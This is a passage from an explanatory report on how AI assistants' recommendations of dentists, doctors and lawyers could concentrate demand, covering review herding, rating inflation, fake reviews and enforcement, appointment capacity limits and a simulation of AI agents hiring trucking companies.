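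If assistants choose largely by review count, each town is rather like one of MusicLab's eight worlds. Towns with similar dentists could end up favouring different kinds of dentist, depending on who collected reviews first. Luck probably matters more in the professions than it did in MusicLab, because listeners can judge a song in three minutes, while most patients can't judge a root canal at all. But a lead can't grow as far, because a popular dentist fills up, while a song can be downloaded any number of times.

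### One vote at the start

Download counts affect what people choose, and herding also affects what they report afterwards. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) measured this effect on a news site where users vote comments up or down. The researchers gave randomly chosen comments either one up-vote or one down-vote and left the rest alone. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*.

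The next person to see a comment that had been given an extra up-vote was 32% more likely to vote it up too. For example, if 10 in 100 viewers would otherwise have voted it up, about 13 did. By the end, these comments scored 25% higher on average than untouched ones. They were also 30% more likely to reach a score of 10, on a site where the mean was 1.9, according to Aral's *The Problem With Online Ratings* in MIT Sloan Management Review.

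Down-votes had no such lasting effect. They drew more down-votes, but even more up-votes from people who thought the comment had been treated unfairly. Herding appeared in politics, culture and business, but not in economics, IT or general news.

Taylor (2013), in a *Science* paper on social influence bias, reported little sign that the up-vote had simply attracted friendlier voters. The same kinds of users voted, and a larger share of their votes were positive, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

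A 4.3-star rating can't grow by 25% as a vote total can, because it would exceed five stars. The evidence on star ratings is mostly weaker. Aral describes planning to give a New York restaurant three stars, then giving it four after noticing a glowing five-star review beside the form. In a small test that Aral cites, 66 students rated a CD without seeing anyone else's opinion, and their scores formed a bell curve around the middle, while Amazon's ratings of the same CD were mostly five stars. People who buy a CD are more likely to like it than students who are handed one, so herding may explain only part of the difference.

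When an assistant tells a patient that a practice is among the best in town, the recommendation is something like that first up-vote. It probably affects the patient's review, though nobody seems to have tested this. The correction that protected comments from unfair down-votes is also likely to be weaker for professionals. Anyone on a news site can read a comment and up-vote it in seconds, but only a dentist's patients can honestly answer a one-star review. A new practice may therefore be stuck with an unfair first review for a while.

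### When nearly everyone scores 4.8

Ratings can also stop reinforcing themselves because they no longer distinguish between providers. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019) studied a large online marketplace where employers hire freelancers for work such as programming and design. The share of freelancers' ratings that were five stars rose from 33% to 85% in six years. Average scores also rose in the four other marketplaces they had data on.

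The work might have improved, or the raters might have become more lenient. For ten months the marketplace also asked employers for a private rating, which neither the worker nor other employers could see. Private scores fell over that period while public scores for the same jobs rose. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% publicly gave four stars or more. Almost nobody gave a good private rating and a bad public one.

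The researchers also trained a model on early reviews to predict star ratings from the written comments, then applied it to later reviews. The comments had become more positive, but by much less than the ratings. More than half of the rise in ratings came from employers lowering their standards.

Filippas and colleagues explain this by raters' reluctance to give bad ratings. A bad rating can hurt the worker, who may complain, and most people want to avoid both. As bad ratings become rarer, each does more damage, so raters become even more reluctant to give one. When the marketplace began showing batches of the private scores to future employers, those scores started to rise at once, although the written comments barely changed. Anonymity did not prevent inflation once the scores had consequences for workers.

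They expect rating inflation to be worse where the rater and the rated deal with each other personally. Most professional services work this way. A patient who will see the same dentist again in six months has a good reason to give a generous rating.

As scores inflate, rankings depend more on the number of reviews. Suppose one dentist averages 4.8 from 400 reviews and another 4.9 from 50. The formula above gives them 4.78 and 4.73, so the established dentist ranks first despite the lower average, because the formula still assumes that an ordinary review is 4.3 stars. If the imaginary reviews are reset to 4.8, the results are 4.80 and 4.87, and the dentist with 50 reviews ranks first. An assistant or directory that never updates this assumption will favour established practices more each year as scores rise.

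Written reviews have inflated less than star ratings. An assistant can read 400 of them in seconds, far more than a patient would, and may notice that a 4.8-star dentist's patients keep mentioning fillings that fell out. Using the text this way would make reviews informative again, but it is unclear how much today's assistants rely on it.

### Bought reviews and requested ones

A provider who doesn't want to wait for real reviews can buy fake ones. The new dentist with five genuine reviews would need only 14 fake five-star reviews to rank above the established dentist with 400. Real patients would then arrive and leave reviews of their own. Aral points out that deleting a fake review later doesn't undo its effect, because it has already influenced the real reviewers who saw it.

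Reviews are easy to buy. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes black markets for Amazon and Google Maps reviews that operate openly, often through Facebook. Sellers and business owners offer free products or commissions for five-star reviews, and specialised websites coordinate people or bots to post them.

Small, owner-run businesses have the most reason to post fake reviews. A study that Aral describes compared hotel reviews on TripAdvisor, where anyone could post, with those on Expedia, where only people who had booked through the site could. The share of five-star reviews on TripAdvisor, relative to Expedia, was higher for independent hotels than for chains. Most dental and legal practices resemble independent hotels more than chains, and new practices have a further motive because they start with few or no reviews.

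Providers can also ask for reviews. Suppose two practices each treat 1,000 patients a year, and their patients are equally happy. One texts every patient a link and 15% respond, so it gains 150 reviews. The other doesn't ask, and the 2% who leave a review anyway give it 20. Review counts therefore depend partly on how persistently a practice asks, which is one reason doctors hire firms to manage their reviews.

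In the United States, businesses may ask customers for reviews, but most forms of cheating are illegal. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC)'s Consumer Reviews Rule, which took effect in October 2024, covers fake reviews, undisclosed reviews by insiders and relatives, and the suppression of negative reviews. Businesses may not offer a discount or free product on condition that the review is positive, and penalties run up to $53,088 per violation, according to Mondaq's *FTC Signals Heightened Enforcement of New Consumer Review Rule*.

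The FTC took its first public action under the rule more than a year later, in December 2025, when it sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies (Inside Privacy, *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*). The law firm DLA Piper (2025) took the letters as a sign that the agency will actively look for violations, and said that professional firms, such as law or medical offices, could be involved.

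In May 2026 the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, which allegedly had no technicians of its own. According to Inside Privacy, the complaint describes invented local businesses with nearby addresses, five-star reviews by employees and their relatives, and reviews that the company bought. In October a federal court halted Digital Forensics Corporation, which offered help to victims of sexual blackmail, over FTC allegations that included deceptive reviews. In November the clothing retailer SHEIN agreed to pay $100 million to settle claims that included suppressing negative reviews. Newsroom America carried both announcements. The SHEIN settlement also covered late deliveries and other complaints, so the $100 million was not only for suppressing reviews.

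The agency has been more lenient with companies that make the tools. In 2024 it obtained an order against Rytr, whose AI writing assistant could generate consumer reviews, but later withdrew it on its own initiative, which DLA Piper calls exceptionally rare.

British enforcement is broader and harder to interpret. The Competition and Markets Authority can now fine companies directly for breaking consumer law. It has opened 20 investigations and since April 2026 has imposed fines of over £11.8 million, according to *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026). Those totals cover all areas of consumer law. The six newest cases include an airline, a parking company and a driving school, but no doctor, dentist or law firm.

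So far, federal enforcement consists of a handful of cases against conspicuous offenders, although a few dozen fake reviews can change a small practice's ranking. These cases don't show whether the number of fake reviews has fallen. A federal agency is unlikely to pursue a dentist who got a cousin to write three reviews, though the fine per violation would be substantial.

### Is the loop only learning?

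It is reasonable to object that none of this is a problem. A client who picks a doctor with 400 good reviews over one with three is being sensible. If good providers attract clients, whose reviews then attract more clients, clients are learning who is good, and the resulting concentration is desirable.

That is partly right, because in the adjusted-rating example the cautious ranking protected patients from newcomers who might be bad, and a better newcomer still moved ahead after a few dozen reviews. Banning the use of reviews would leave clients worse off.

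But an assistant learns only about the providers it sends clients to, so it corrects ratings that are too high and not ones that are too low. Suppose a dentist who truly averages 4.2 starts with five lucky five-star reviews. The adjusted rating is 4.44, so patients come, and by the hundredth review it has fallen to about 4.25. Another dentist, who truly averages 4.6, starts with four five-star reviews and a one-star review. The adjusted rating is 4.28, lower than that of a dentist with no reviews. If patients only go where the assistant sends them, none come, and the rating stays at 4.28.

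Herding also weakens the argument, because if later reviewers partly copy earlier ones, 400 reviews contain less information than 400 independent opinions. An assistant that counts them all equally will be too confident.

The objection also assumes that reviews measure what clients need to know. Reviews of professional services mostly measure manners and waiting times, and more reviews only measure those more precisely. Cardell (2026), in *Update on the CMA's private dentistry market study*, reports the Competition and Markets Authority's emerging finding that British private dental patients "are unable to make well-informed choices". A feedback loop based on these patients' opinions may converge quickly, and with high confidence, on the dentist with the most pleasant waiting room rather than the best treatment. This worry is smaller for services where clients can easily recognise a bad result,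 such as a conveyancing lawyer missing the completion date.

### When early luck lasts

How long an early lead lasts depends a good deal on how sharply assistants respond to review counts. Suppose two equally good dentists open on the same day with one review each, and every new patient leaves a review.

| How new patients choose | Long-run split of patients |
|---|---|
| All in proportion to review counts | Any split is equally likely |
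| All go to the dentist with more reviews | Practically 100–0 |
| 30% in proportion to review counts, 70% evenly | 50–50 |
| 30% go to the dentist with more reviews, 70% evenly | 65–35 |

The top row is Pólya's urn, a classic problem in probability. The split eventually settles at a level determined by luck, mostly in the first few reviews. If both dentists start with one review, there is an even chance that one of them ends up with more than three quarters of the patients. If both start with 50, the final split falls between 60–40 and 40–60 about 95% of the time.

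In the third row, a lead fades because it affects only 30% of patients and the rest choose in other ways. In the last row, the dentist with one more review gets all of that 30% and keeps it. An assistant's shortlist works more like the last row, since a provider is either on it or not. But assistants' answers currently vary from one request to the next, which softens the cutoff and makes a lasting lead from luck less likely.

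The dentist with 35% of the patients still collects reviews, so if that dentist is better, the adjusted rating will show it within a year or two. An assistant that looks at ratings as well as review counts will then send that dentist more patients, but if it looks only at counts, the dentist will stay at 35%.

Simulations suggest that this loop adds less to concentration than feared. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 AI agents running on small commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hired trucking companies from a pool of 20 every day for a simulated month, while reviews accumulated. On the first day, before any new reviews existed, the three most popular companies already got 79% of first choices on average.

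To test the effect of reviews, the researchers ran the market with live ratings, with ratings frozen at their starting values, and with each company's true reliability displayed. The top three companies' combined share at the end was 46%, 43% and 46%, respectively. Ten runs of each version could have missed a difference of up to about ten points, but would have revealed a strong rating loop. Feedback from ratings also accounted for the smaller part of the extra concentration in the simulation by Calvano and colleagues.

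Newcomers did better among the truckers than Pallais's results would suggest. One company with a true reliability of 0.90 started with a rating of 0.25 after four unlucky reviews, but ended the month with 81 completed loads and a rating of 0.84. Agents tried it because the favourites were full and had raised their prices. Reliability also had no effect on whether a load arrived, so agents risked very little by trying an unknown company, whereas a patient choosing a surgeon risks a great deal.

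Rankings should change most in professions where reviews are scarce. A law firm can lead its town with 40 reviews. If those average 4.6, a rival averaging 4.8 needs only 14 reviews to pass it on the adjusted rating. If the leader had 400 reviews with the same average, the rival would need 27. When firms have few reviews, it is also easier for a weaker one to get ahead by luck, by asking clients for reviews more persistently, or by buying a dozen.

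## Whether the favourites can serve the extra clients

The fifth premise is that the providers an assistant names can take the clients it sends them. A dentist can collect any number of reviews but has a limited number of appointments. Once those are full, the next patient has to wait, pay more or go to someone else, and each of these limits concentration in a different way.

### The singer and the dentist

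In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen published a theory of why a few performers earn vastly more than others who are nearly as good. The theory depends on two conditions, which the Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly competitive superstars* explains with singers. The first is that buyers see a worse seller as a poor substitute for a better one. For example, several dull concerts don't make up for a great one. The second is that one seller can serve very many buyers at little extra cost. Before the phonograph, the best singer in each town had the local audience, but records let Enrico Caruso sell to listeners in every town.

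Where both conditions hold, a few sellers can get nearly all the demand, creating a winner-take-all market. Adler (2005), in *Stardom and Talent*, disputes Rosen's view that stars reach the top because they are better. Adler's doubt is reasonable for professions whose clients can't judge the work, since a surgeon may become the favourite through fame alone. But surgeons' hours in the operating theatre limit how many patients they can treat, whether they are favoured for fame or for talent.

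A dentist fails the second condition, because the thousandth filling takes as long as the first. The first condition holds only partly. *How AI, online reviews and rising standards are redrawing the path* (Shryock, 2026) reports a rater8 survey in which three in four patients refuse to book with a provider rated below 4 stars. This is a low minimum rather than a demand for the best. In one large American health system, family doctors and other clinicians who do the same job averaged 4.78 stars, with a standard deviation of 0.13. A clinician rated 4.0 there would be six standard deviations below average, so refusing everyone under 4 stars would rule out almost nobody.

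### How full diaries cap concentration

If each of the town's ten dentists starts with 10% of the town's patients and works at 90% of capacity, each could treat at most 11.1% of the patients (10% divided by 0.9).

In the earlier example, assistants gave the favourite 16% of new patients each year, which would have brought it to 13.9% of all patients after ten years. With this limit, the favourite is full after about two years and can then accept a new patient only when a current one leaves. If a tenth of its patients leave each year, it can take about 11% of the town's new patients, however often assistants name it.

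The same arithmetic gives an upper limit on concentration for the whole town, reached when the favourites are all full and the other dentists have no patients.

| How busy the ten dentists were at first | Largest share one dentist can reach | Highest top-three share | Highest HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11.1% | 33.3% | 1,111 |
| 70% | 14.3% | 42.9% | 1,429 |
| 50% | 20.0% | 60.0% | 2,000 |

If three dentists treat 30% of a town's patients and are already 90% full, an assistant that sent every patient to them could raise their share only to 33.3%. Requests for appointments have no such limit, so the three might receive many more requests while treating only slightly more patients.

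The table assumes that no provider hires staff, buys another practice or works faster. It also leaves out the patients who wait, and what happens to them is the best-documented part of this subject.

### What a tenth of a star does to a diary

The health system with the 4.78 average has 46 hospitals and nearly 1,500 doctors and other clinicians in the upper Midwest. It surveyed randomly selected patients after their visits for about two years before putting the scores on its website in November 2018. *Quality Disclosure, Demand, and Congestion* (Chartock, 2022) measures the effect of those scores with a regression discontinuity design, which relies on how the site rounds them. A doctor averaging 4.749 appears as 4.7 and one averaging 4.750 as 4.8, although their patients rate them almost identically. If the second doctor gets more new patients, the displayed number must be the reason.

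Family clinicians whose scores fell just short of the next tenth saw about 5.5 new patients a month. Those just above that cutoff saw 2.96 more, an increase of 54%. Being just above the cutoff made no difference before the system published the scores, which suggests that patients were responding to the score shown on the website.

The extra tenth of a star also added 2.7 days, or 30.5%, to the 8.8 days that new patients had been waiting for an appointment. Existing patients of the same clinicians waited about 1.7 days longer, on top of 12.8. They had picked their doctor before any stars appeared, so they gained nothing from the ratings and had to share their doctor with more people.

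Three more patients a month could lengthen waits by almost a third if clinicians were already nearly fully booked, even though the average clinician had 178 visits a month. In the simplest model of a queue, with one server and customers arriving at random, the average wait is proportional to r / (1 − r), where r is the share of capacity in use. That ratio is 1 when the server is half busy, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. Three extra visits on top of 178 is an increase of 1.7%, which would take a clinician from 93% booked to about 94.5% and lengthen the average wait by about 30%. Real diaries are more complicated than this, and each new patient also comes back for later visits, but waits are bound to rise sharply with demand when a diary has little room left.

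Chartock also found that the highest-rated clinicians took fewer new patients overall, about 1.6 fewer a month for each extra tenth of a star. This is probably because their lists were already full. An assistant that relies on ratings, as the models in the physician experiment did, will therefore often recommend the doctors least able to take new patients.

The response came almost entirely from patients choosing physicians. The extra tenth doubled the number of new patients for clinicians with a medical degree, but the gain for nurse practitioners and physician assistants was only 6.5%, which was not clearly different from zero. Paediatrics, internal medicine, cancer care and obstetrics showed no clear effect either. Patients often reach specialists by referral, so ratings have less influence on their choice, but Chartock also had far fewer observations for those fields and could have missed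 a moderate effect.

The 54% is high compared with other estimates. *Information and Disparities in Health Care Quality* (Brown, Hansman and colleagues, 2023) examines a website that for a time displayed star ratings of general practices in England, where care is free. By Chartock's account, half a star raised enrolment there by 22%, which is a smaller response but still a large one. Chartock suggests that Midwestern patients trusted their scores more because the scores came from random surveys, and that these patients had few other ratings to consult.

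### Waiting as a price

Patients in Chartock's health system paid the same for any doctor in it, so a popular doctor could not charge more. The wait did the work that a price does elsewhere. In Chartock's model, a patient joins the queue for the better-rated doctor if

v × e^(−dt) > c

Here v is the value of seeing that doctor today, t is the wait, d is how fast that value falls with waiting, and c is the cost of getting on the list.

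Suppose a patient values seeing the better doctor at $100 and puts the trouble of booking at $20. For a routine check-up that loses 5% of its value with each day of waiting, the patient will accept a wait of up to about 32 days. For an infected tooth, where the loss is 20% a day, the limit is about 8 days. As the queue grows, more patients reach their limit and go elsewhere. The wait stops growing when the number of people joining each month equals the number the doctor can see.

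In this model, capacity sets the favourite doctor's share of patients, and the length of the queue reflects how many more would have liked to come. Patients who can wait stay with the favourite, and the rest go to other doctors. Real patients divided less neatly. Chartock found that patients with conditions that can lead to an emergency department visit if untreated also waited 2.4 days longer for a doctor rated a tenth of a star higher.

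### Five-star doctors fill up first

Bookings on Zocdoc, an American website on which patients compare and book doctors, show what happens to clients the favourites cannot serve. *Differential Impacts of Online Ratings in the Market for Medical Services* (Kaye, Luca and Vats, 2024) uses copies of the site's public calendars made every night from February 2016 to April 2017. They cover 5.8 million appointments offered by more than 2,000 primary care doctors in eight metropolitan areas, mostly around New York. A slot counts as booked if it disappeared from the calendar at least three days before its date. Zocdoc rounded ratings to the nearest half star, so a doctor averaging 4.74 appeared with 4.5 stars and one averaging 4.75 with five.

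Crossing that threshold roughly doubled a doctor's weekly bookings and cut vacant appointments by about 40%. If both groups offered the same number of appointments, these figures imply that three days ahead, patients had booked about 57% of the five-star doctors' slots and 29% of the others'.

The five-star doctors' lead grew until about a week before the appointment date and then shrank, because their slots were running out. About a third of the bookings with 4.5-star doctors and more than half of those with 4-star doctors came on the last day, though some of these may be slots that the doctors withdrew. Patients eventually booked most of the appointments offered by all three groups, so the rating mainly affected which doctors filled up first.

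The doubling comes from a preliminary draft, and some of it may have other causes. Doctors' averages bunch just above 4.75, and some reviews had vanished from the site, so a few doctors may have pushed their own averages past that threshold. Zocdoc may also have listed five-star doctors higher on the page, in which case their position explains part of the result. *Digitizing Doctor Demand* (Luca and Vats, 2013), an earlier study of Manhattan, found a smaller response, in which an extra half star raised the chance that a doctor filled an appointment by 10%. The two measures differ, since the chance of filling an appointment can't rise much for a doctor who is already nearly full.

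Both studies cover ordinary websites, where a patient who finds the five-star doctors fully booked can scroll down to the next one. A patient given only three names by an AI assistant has to ask for another. Many will, but nobody has measured how many take the fourth name and how many wait for one of the first three.

### Fifty agents, twenty trucking companies

The freight simulation described in the previous section comes closest to testing a market in which AI does all the choosing. Ezaki and colleagues built it to see what happens when all the agents prefer the same supplier and that supplier can't expand. Each day, each of the 50 agents had one load to ship and ranked three of the 20 carriers for it. The load went to the agent's first choice if that carrier had room, otherwise to the second, then the third. If all three were full, the load wasn't shipped and the shipper paid a penalty.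 Total capacity was 1.3 times average demand. A carrier that turned freight away raised its price the next day, and one with empty trucks lowered it.

On the first day the favourite attracted up to 76% of requests. Agents running on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had the same favourite, the cheapest of the reliable, established companies. It could not serve all these requests. The largest carrier could move 70 tons a day and the average load weighed 16 tons, so the favourite had room for about four loads but received as many as 38 requests. The three largest carriers together could move only about a quarter of the day's freight, but the three most popular drew 79% of first choices.

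The market then spread the requests out. The favourite's price reached the maximum the simulation allowed within 13 days, and its share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12% in the run the researchers describe in detail. The top three's share settled at around 42%, or 46% when the researchers added five more runs, compared with 18% under random choice. Companies with no ratings picked up some of the overflow, so the cold start problem did not appear.

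The average price shippers paid rose from 0.53 to 0.96 on the simulation's scale, and their gain from each load, after paying that price, fell by half.

Prices and refusals from full companies both pushed agents away from the favourite, but refusals had the larger effect. In a second set of runs, when prices adjusted at a fifth of the normal speed, the favourite still had 41% of requests on the second day, compared with 23% normally. By day 30, its share was between 15% and 17% at every speed. The unrated companies still carried 160 loads, against 196 with normal prices. Price changes mainly made the spread of requests faster and more expensive. This result is the most useful for dentistry and medicine, where fees hardly change.

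The top three companies' share of first choices also varied widely, from 31–35% in some simulated markets to 62–69% in others. Most of that variation came from differences between the sets of companies, and showing agents each company's true reliability did not reduce it.

### What made a difference in the simulation

The researchers tried four changes to the basic market, one at a time.

| Change | Top three's share of first choices at the end |
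|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Show each company's remaining capacity | 29% |
| Split the agents among three AI companies' models | 41% |
| Keep the list in a fixed order | about 42% |
| Show how popular each company is | about 44% |

Only the display of remaining capacity had a clear effect. It cut concentration by a third by keeping requests from piling up on a few carriers on the first day, when the HHI of requests was about 1,100, compared with 3,100 without the display. Few loads went unserved, and shippers' gains more than doubled, from 0.19 to 0.41 per unit shipped. The combined gains of shippers and carriers also rose, so shippers did not benefit only at carriers' expense. Open appointments provide the same information about doctors, but assistants usually can't see them.

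Mixing models from different companies did little because the models picked the same favourite. With five runs, Ezaki and colleagues could not rule out a modest benefit, but the result fits the earlier point that rival assistants reading the same directory may well recommend the same providers.

Changing the number of companies on each agent's list had a larger effect than any other change except the capacity display. With OpenAI's model, the top three companies got 26% to 31% of first choices when lists had three to ten companies, 40% when they had 15, and 43% when they had all 20. The top three's share reached 51% with Google's model and never exceeded 31% with Anthropic's.

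The simulation doesn't show that an assistant's shortlist of three is safe. It drew a new random shortlist for each agent, so the favourite was missing from most of them. A random list of three of the 20 companies includes any given company only 15% of the time. An assistant that gives all its users the same three names puts the favourite on every list.

In one variant, the researchers replaced the AI models with a single fixed formula that all 50 shippers used. With all 20 companies on the list, every shipper asked the same three and had no fallback. Shippers found carriers for only 23% of loads, compared with about 90% when AI agents chose.

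The simulation probably exaggerates the first-day pile-up, as the researchers say, because all 50 agents had nearly identical instructions. But it makes adjustment look too easy, because a refused load moves to the next company instantly and at no cost, and nothing ties a shipper to the company it used the day before. Carriers also can't buy more trucks, so the simulation can't show how a favourite would respond to its success over several years.

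### When fees can't rise

Patients switch providers much less readily than freight customers do. A load has to go out the same day, so a full carrier loses the customer at once. A patient can wait three weeks for a check-up, and as long as many are willing to, the favourite stays fully booked and other providers gain patients only slowly.

Most of a dentist's appointments also go to long-standing patients, whereas every shipper in the simulation could choose again each day. Competition for a popular dentist's few openings may therefore be intense, even while each dentist's share of all patients barely changes.

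Insurers fix most fees in advance in American medicine and dentistry, so the price changes that sped up the movement of patients to other dentists in the simulation are missing. Most of that movement came from dentists turning patients away, even when prices hardly changed, so demand should still overflow to other dentists, but more slowly, and patients would wait longer instead of paying more.

Ratings can reduce a favourite's capacity while raising demand for their services. Eyring (2020), in *Disclosing Physician Ratings*, found that after a health system began publishing patients' ratings of its doctors, they spent more time with patients, which improved both the ratings and more objective measures of quality. If a doctor's visits lengthen from 20 minutes to 22, an eight-hour day has room for about 22 patients instead of 24.

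Lawyers, financial advisers and cosmetic dentists can raise their fees, and advisers can also raise their minimum investment. In the simulation, agents told to put cost first paid 0.50 on average, while those told to put reliability first paid 1.48 for carriers that were almost twice as reliable. Clients of a town's divorce lawyers would probably divide in the same way, with the favourites keeping those who pay most.

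Concentration then shows up more in revenue than in client numbers. If one law firm has 15% of a city's clients and charges twice what its rivals do, it has 26% of the revenue. The higher fee need not reflect better work, since clients can't judge the work and may take a high fee as a sign of quality.

### Hiring, buying and working by video

This assumes that the favourite stays the same size. A practice that turns people away every week has good reason to grow, and some of that growth costs almost nothing. Luca and Vats found that doctors whose Zocdoc appointments filled up went on to offer more of them. These doctors listed only about seven short appointments a day at first, so they would probably have filled some of the extra slots by phone anyway. Late cancellations and postponements also open up slots, which Zocdoc's chief executive put at 10% to 20% of all appointments. An assistant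 that could book directly might fill many of these within the hour.

Providers usually grow by hiring. If an assistant recommends a clinic, the clinic can give the patient to anyone on its staff, so each hire adds capacity, whereas a doctor recommended by name is limited by their own diary. Hiring also changes what a recommendation means, because a client who asks for a good law firm may never meet the partner whose reputation got the firm recommended.

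Chartock's data suggest two limits on this. First, patients responded to an extra tenth of a star in a physician's rating but hardly at all to one in a nurse practitioner's, so they did not treat the staff as interchangeable. Second, the ratings mostly moved patients between clinicians in the same health system. The clear increase was in patients who had already seen someone else there, about two more a month on a base of 3.5. The number of patients new to the system did not clearly change. Demand became more concentrated among the system's doctors, but the system did not gain a larger share of the market, at least in the first ten months.

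A firm can also grow by buying its rivals, which raises concentration much faster than recommendations do. If the favourite in the ten-dentist town buys three other practices, it immediately has 40% of the patients and the HHI rises from 1,000 to 2,200, even if no patient changes dentist. That is twice the most that recommendations can produce before the favourite's diary is full, as shown in the first row of the table above. Dental chains and private equity investors in the United States have been buying practices for years, for reasons unrelated to AI.

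Assistants could give chains another reason to buy practices. A practice with 900 reviews is already visible, and its new owner gets the reviews as well as the chairs. A chain with money can therefore legally skip the wait that a newcomer might face to collect 100 reviews if most patients ask assistants, as described in the previous section. The owner can then send overflow from the well-known branch to its quieter ones, so patients who think they are going to a rival may be paying the same company.

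This will depend partly on whether assistants show who owns a practice. If each branch keeps its old name, a shortlist of three could be three branches of one chain. The top-three share of recommendations would then look moderate even though one owner received them all.

Video appointments let more clients reach a provider but add no hours to the day. A therapist who can hold 25 sessions a week in person can hold 25 on video. Suppose ten towns with ten equally busy therapists each become a single market of 100. If every therapist starts out 90% booked, one who fills every session will have only 1.1% of the clients, and the HHI can't exceed about 111, a tenth of what it could reach in one town. Remote work therefore makes concentration among individual professionals less likely, even though it lets a famous one draw clients from much further away.

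It does the opposite for firms that can hire anywhere. A company that employs 40 of those 100 therapists has 40% of the combined market and could appear on the shortlist in all ten towns. Licensing slows this in the United States, because a professional usually needs a licence in the client's state.

### How many more clients AI lets a professional see

AI could let professionals serve more clients in the time they have. The best evidence is about scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. A study of five American hospitals over more than two years found that clinicians who adopted scribes spent 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation, a cut of 10%, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*. They saw about one extra patient every two weeks.

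The trade news site TechTarget reported that clinicians who used an AI scribe for at least half of their visits saw one more patient a week. These clinicians may have been the ones with the most to gain from it, so the scribe's effect may be smaller than the comparison suggests.

*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result at the University of California, San Francisco. It compared 698 physicians who adopted a scribe with 867 who did not, across 1.2 million visits. Adopters saw 0.8 more patients a week, though the true figure could be anywhere from almost none to 1.6. Researchers from the same university helped lead the five-hospital study, so the two results may be based partly on the same doctors.

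These gains are small compared with the effect of ratings. Half a visit to one visit a week is two to four a month, roughly enough for a first appointment with each of the three extra patients that a tenth of a star brought to Chartock's clinicians, but it leaves little for their second and third visits. The clinicians in the five-hospital study saw only about 20 patients a week, according to The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds*, so half a visit is a gain of 2.5%. A gain of that size would raise the favourite's maximum share in the ten-dentist town from 11.1% to 11.4%. Busier clinics might gain more.

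Doctors may also use the time they save for something other than seeing more patients. At San Francisco, nobody required adopters to see more, and some probably went home earlier. Adopters also billed slightly more per visit. According to a December 2025 *Policy brief*, the business case for scribes depends increasingly on more intensive billing. A hospital that earns more from the same number of patients has less reason to add appointments.

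Writing notes is a small part of a doctor's day, and an AI scribe leaves examination and treatment to the doctor. AI frees much more capacity where it does the main part of the work, such as drafting a contract or preparing a tax return. If AI doubled the number of clients that each of a town's ten equally busy lawyers could handle, the existing clients would take up only 45% of the lawyers' time, down from 90%. The largest share of clients one lawyer could reach would rise from 11.1% to 22.2%, and the highest possible HHI from 1,111 to about 2,100. Concentration would get that high only if every client in town preferred the favourites. But the favourites would take much longer to fill up, which would weaken the protection that less famous lawyers have today.

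### Where demand could pile up

The outcome in each profession depends on how much of the work needs the professional's own time, and on whether fees can rise.

| Service | What happens when the favourite is full | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated investing, simple tax returns, standard legal documents | It hardly ever fills up | Winner-take-all demand is possible, across a whole country |
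| Injury law, financial advice from large firms, online therapy | The firm hires more people | Concentration by firm, limited by recruitment |
| Divorce law, advice to wealthy families, cosmetic dentistry | Fees rise | Some concentration of clients, more of revenue |
| Family medicine, insured dentistry, surgery | Waits lengthen and patients go elsewhere | Queues at the favourites, little concentration of clients |

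The first row meets, or nearly meets, both of Rosen's conditions. An investment program that follows fixed rules can take on another hundred thousand customers by paying for more computing and some support staff. Clients do not need it to be nearby, and many would see no point in using the second-best one. If assistants recommend the same two or three such services, those services will have the capacity to serve most clients.

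Injury law is the hardest field to classify. An injury firm can sign up clients faster than its own lawyers can handle their cases, then hire more lawyers or refer cases to other firms for a share of the fee. A shortlisted firm can collect a large share of the clients while dozens of less visible lawyers do the work, and lawyers who never appear on a list may come to depend on the firms that do. The comparison of 100 cities also found that injury firms were among those that different assistants most often agreed on.

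Patients who can't get in with the favourites keep the lowest-ranked practices busy. This overflow protects those practices less where dentists have plenty of empty chairs, and in a town that is losing population the favourites could absorb most of the patients before they fill up. It also does little for a newly opened practice, which gets overflow patients only after all the established practices within reach are full.

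A service can move up the table if software does some of the work. A solicitor who meets each client and drafts each will by hand might handle a few hundred wills a year. If clients accept a will that software drafts and the solicitor checks for five minutes, one solicitor working 30 hours a week could handle about 17,000 a year.

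## When concentrated demand harms clients

Whether concentrated demand harms clients depends mostly on whether the popular providers do better work than the others. Patients who wait three weeks for a popular dentist, for example, may get better care than they would from a dentist with earlier openings.

Suppose that in the ten-dentist town, 5% of the fillings done by five of the dentists fail within two years, compared with 10% for the other five. If patients spread themselves evenly, 7.5% of fillings fail. Now suppose assistants send 30% of patients to three of the dentists, and the rest stay evenly spread across all ten. If those three all have the lower failure rate, the overall rate falls to 6.75%. If assistants picked them for something unrelated to skill, it stays at about 7.5%. The HHI is 1,210 in both cases.

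Clients have to weigh any gain in quality against longer waits, higher fees and, eventually, fewer new practices to choose from. They may also come to depend on one assistant, which can cost them money even if no practice grows large.

### Do ratings track good work?

The largest study to find a link, *User-Generated Physician Ratings* (Chen 2018), matched 36,787 American doctors rated on Yelp with their Medicare records. The table shows the estimated difference between five-star and one-star doctors.

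| Measure | Average | Difference, five stars against one |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care doctor is board-certified | 73% | +12 points |
| Diabetic patient has the recommended eye exam | 52% | +0.8 points |
| Eligible woman has a mammogram | 67% | +2.5 points |
| Patient has a preventable hospital stay that year | 4% | −0.35 points |

All four differences favour the higher-rated doctors, but few patients choose between a one-star doctor and a five-star one. In the physician experiment by Gillani and Baig, ratings ran from 3.9 to 4.7, which is a fifth of the gap between one star and five. Based on Chen's figures, the better-rated doctor would be about 2.4 percentage points more likely to be board-certified, and five more eligible women in every 1,000 would have a mammogram. The models in the experiment picked that doctor 31 percentage points more often.

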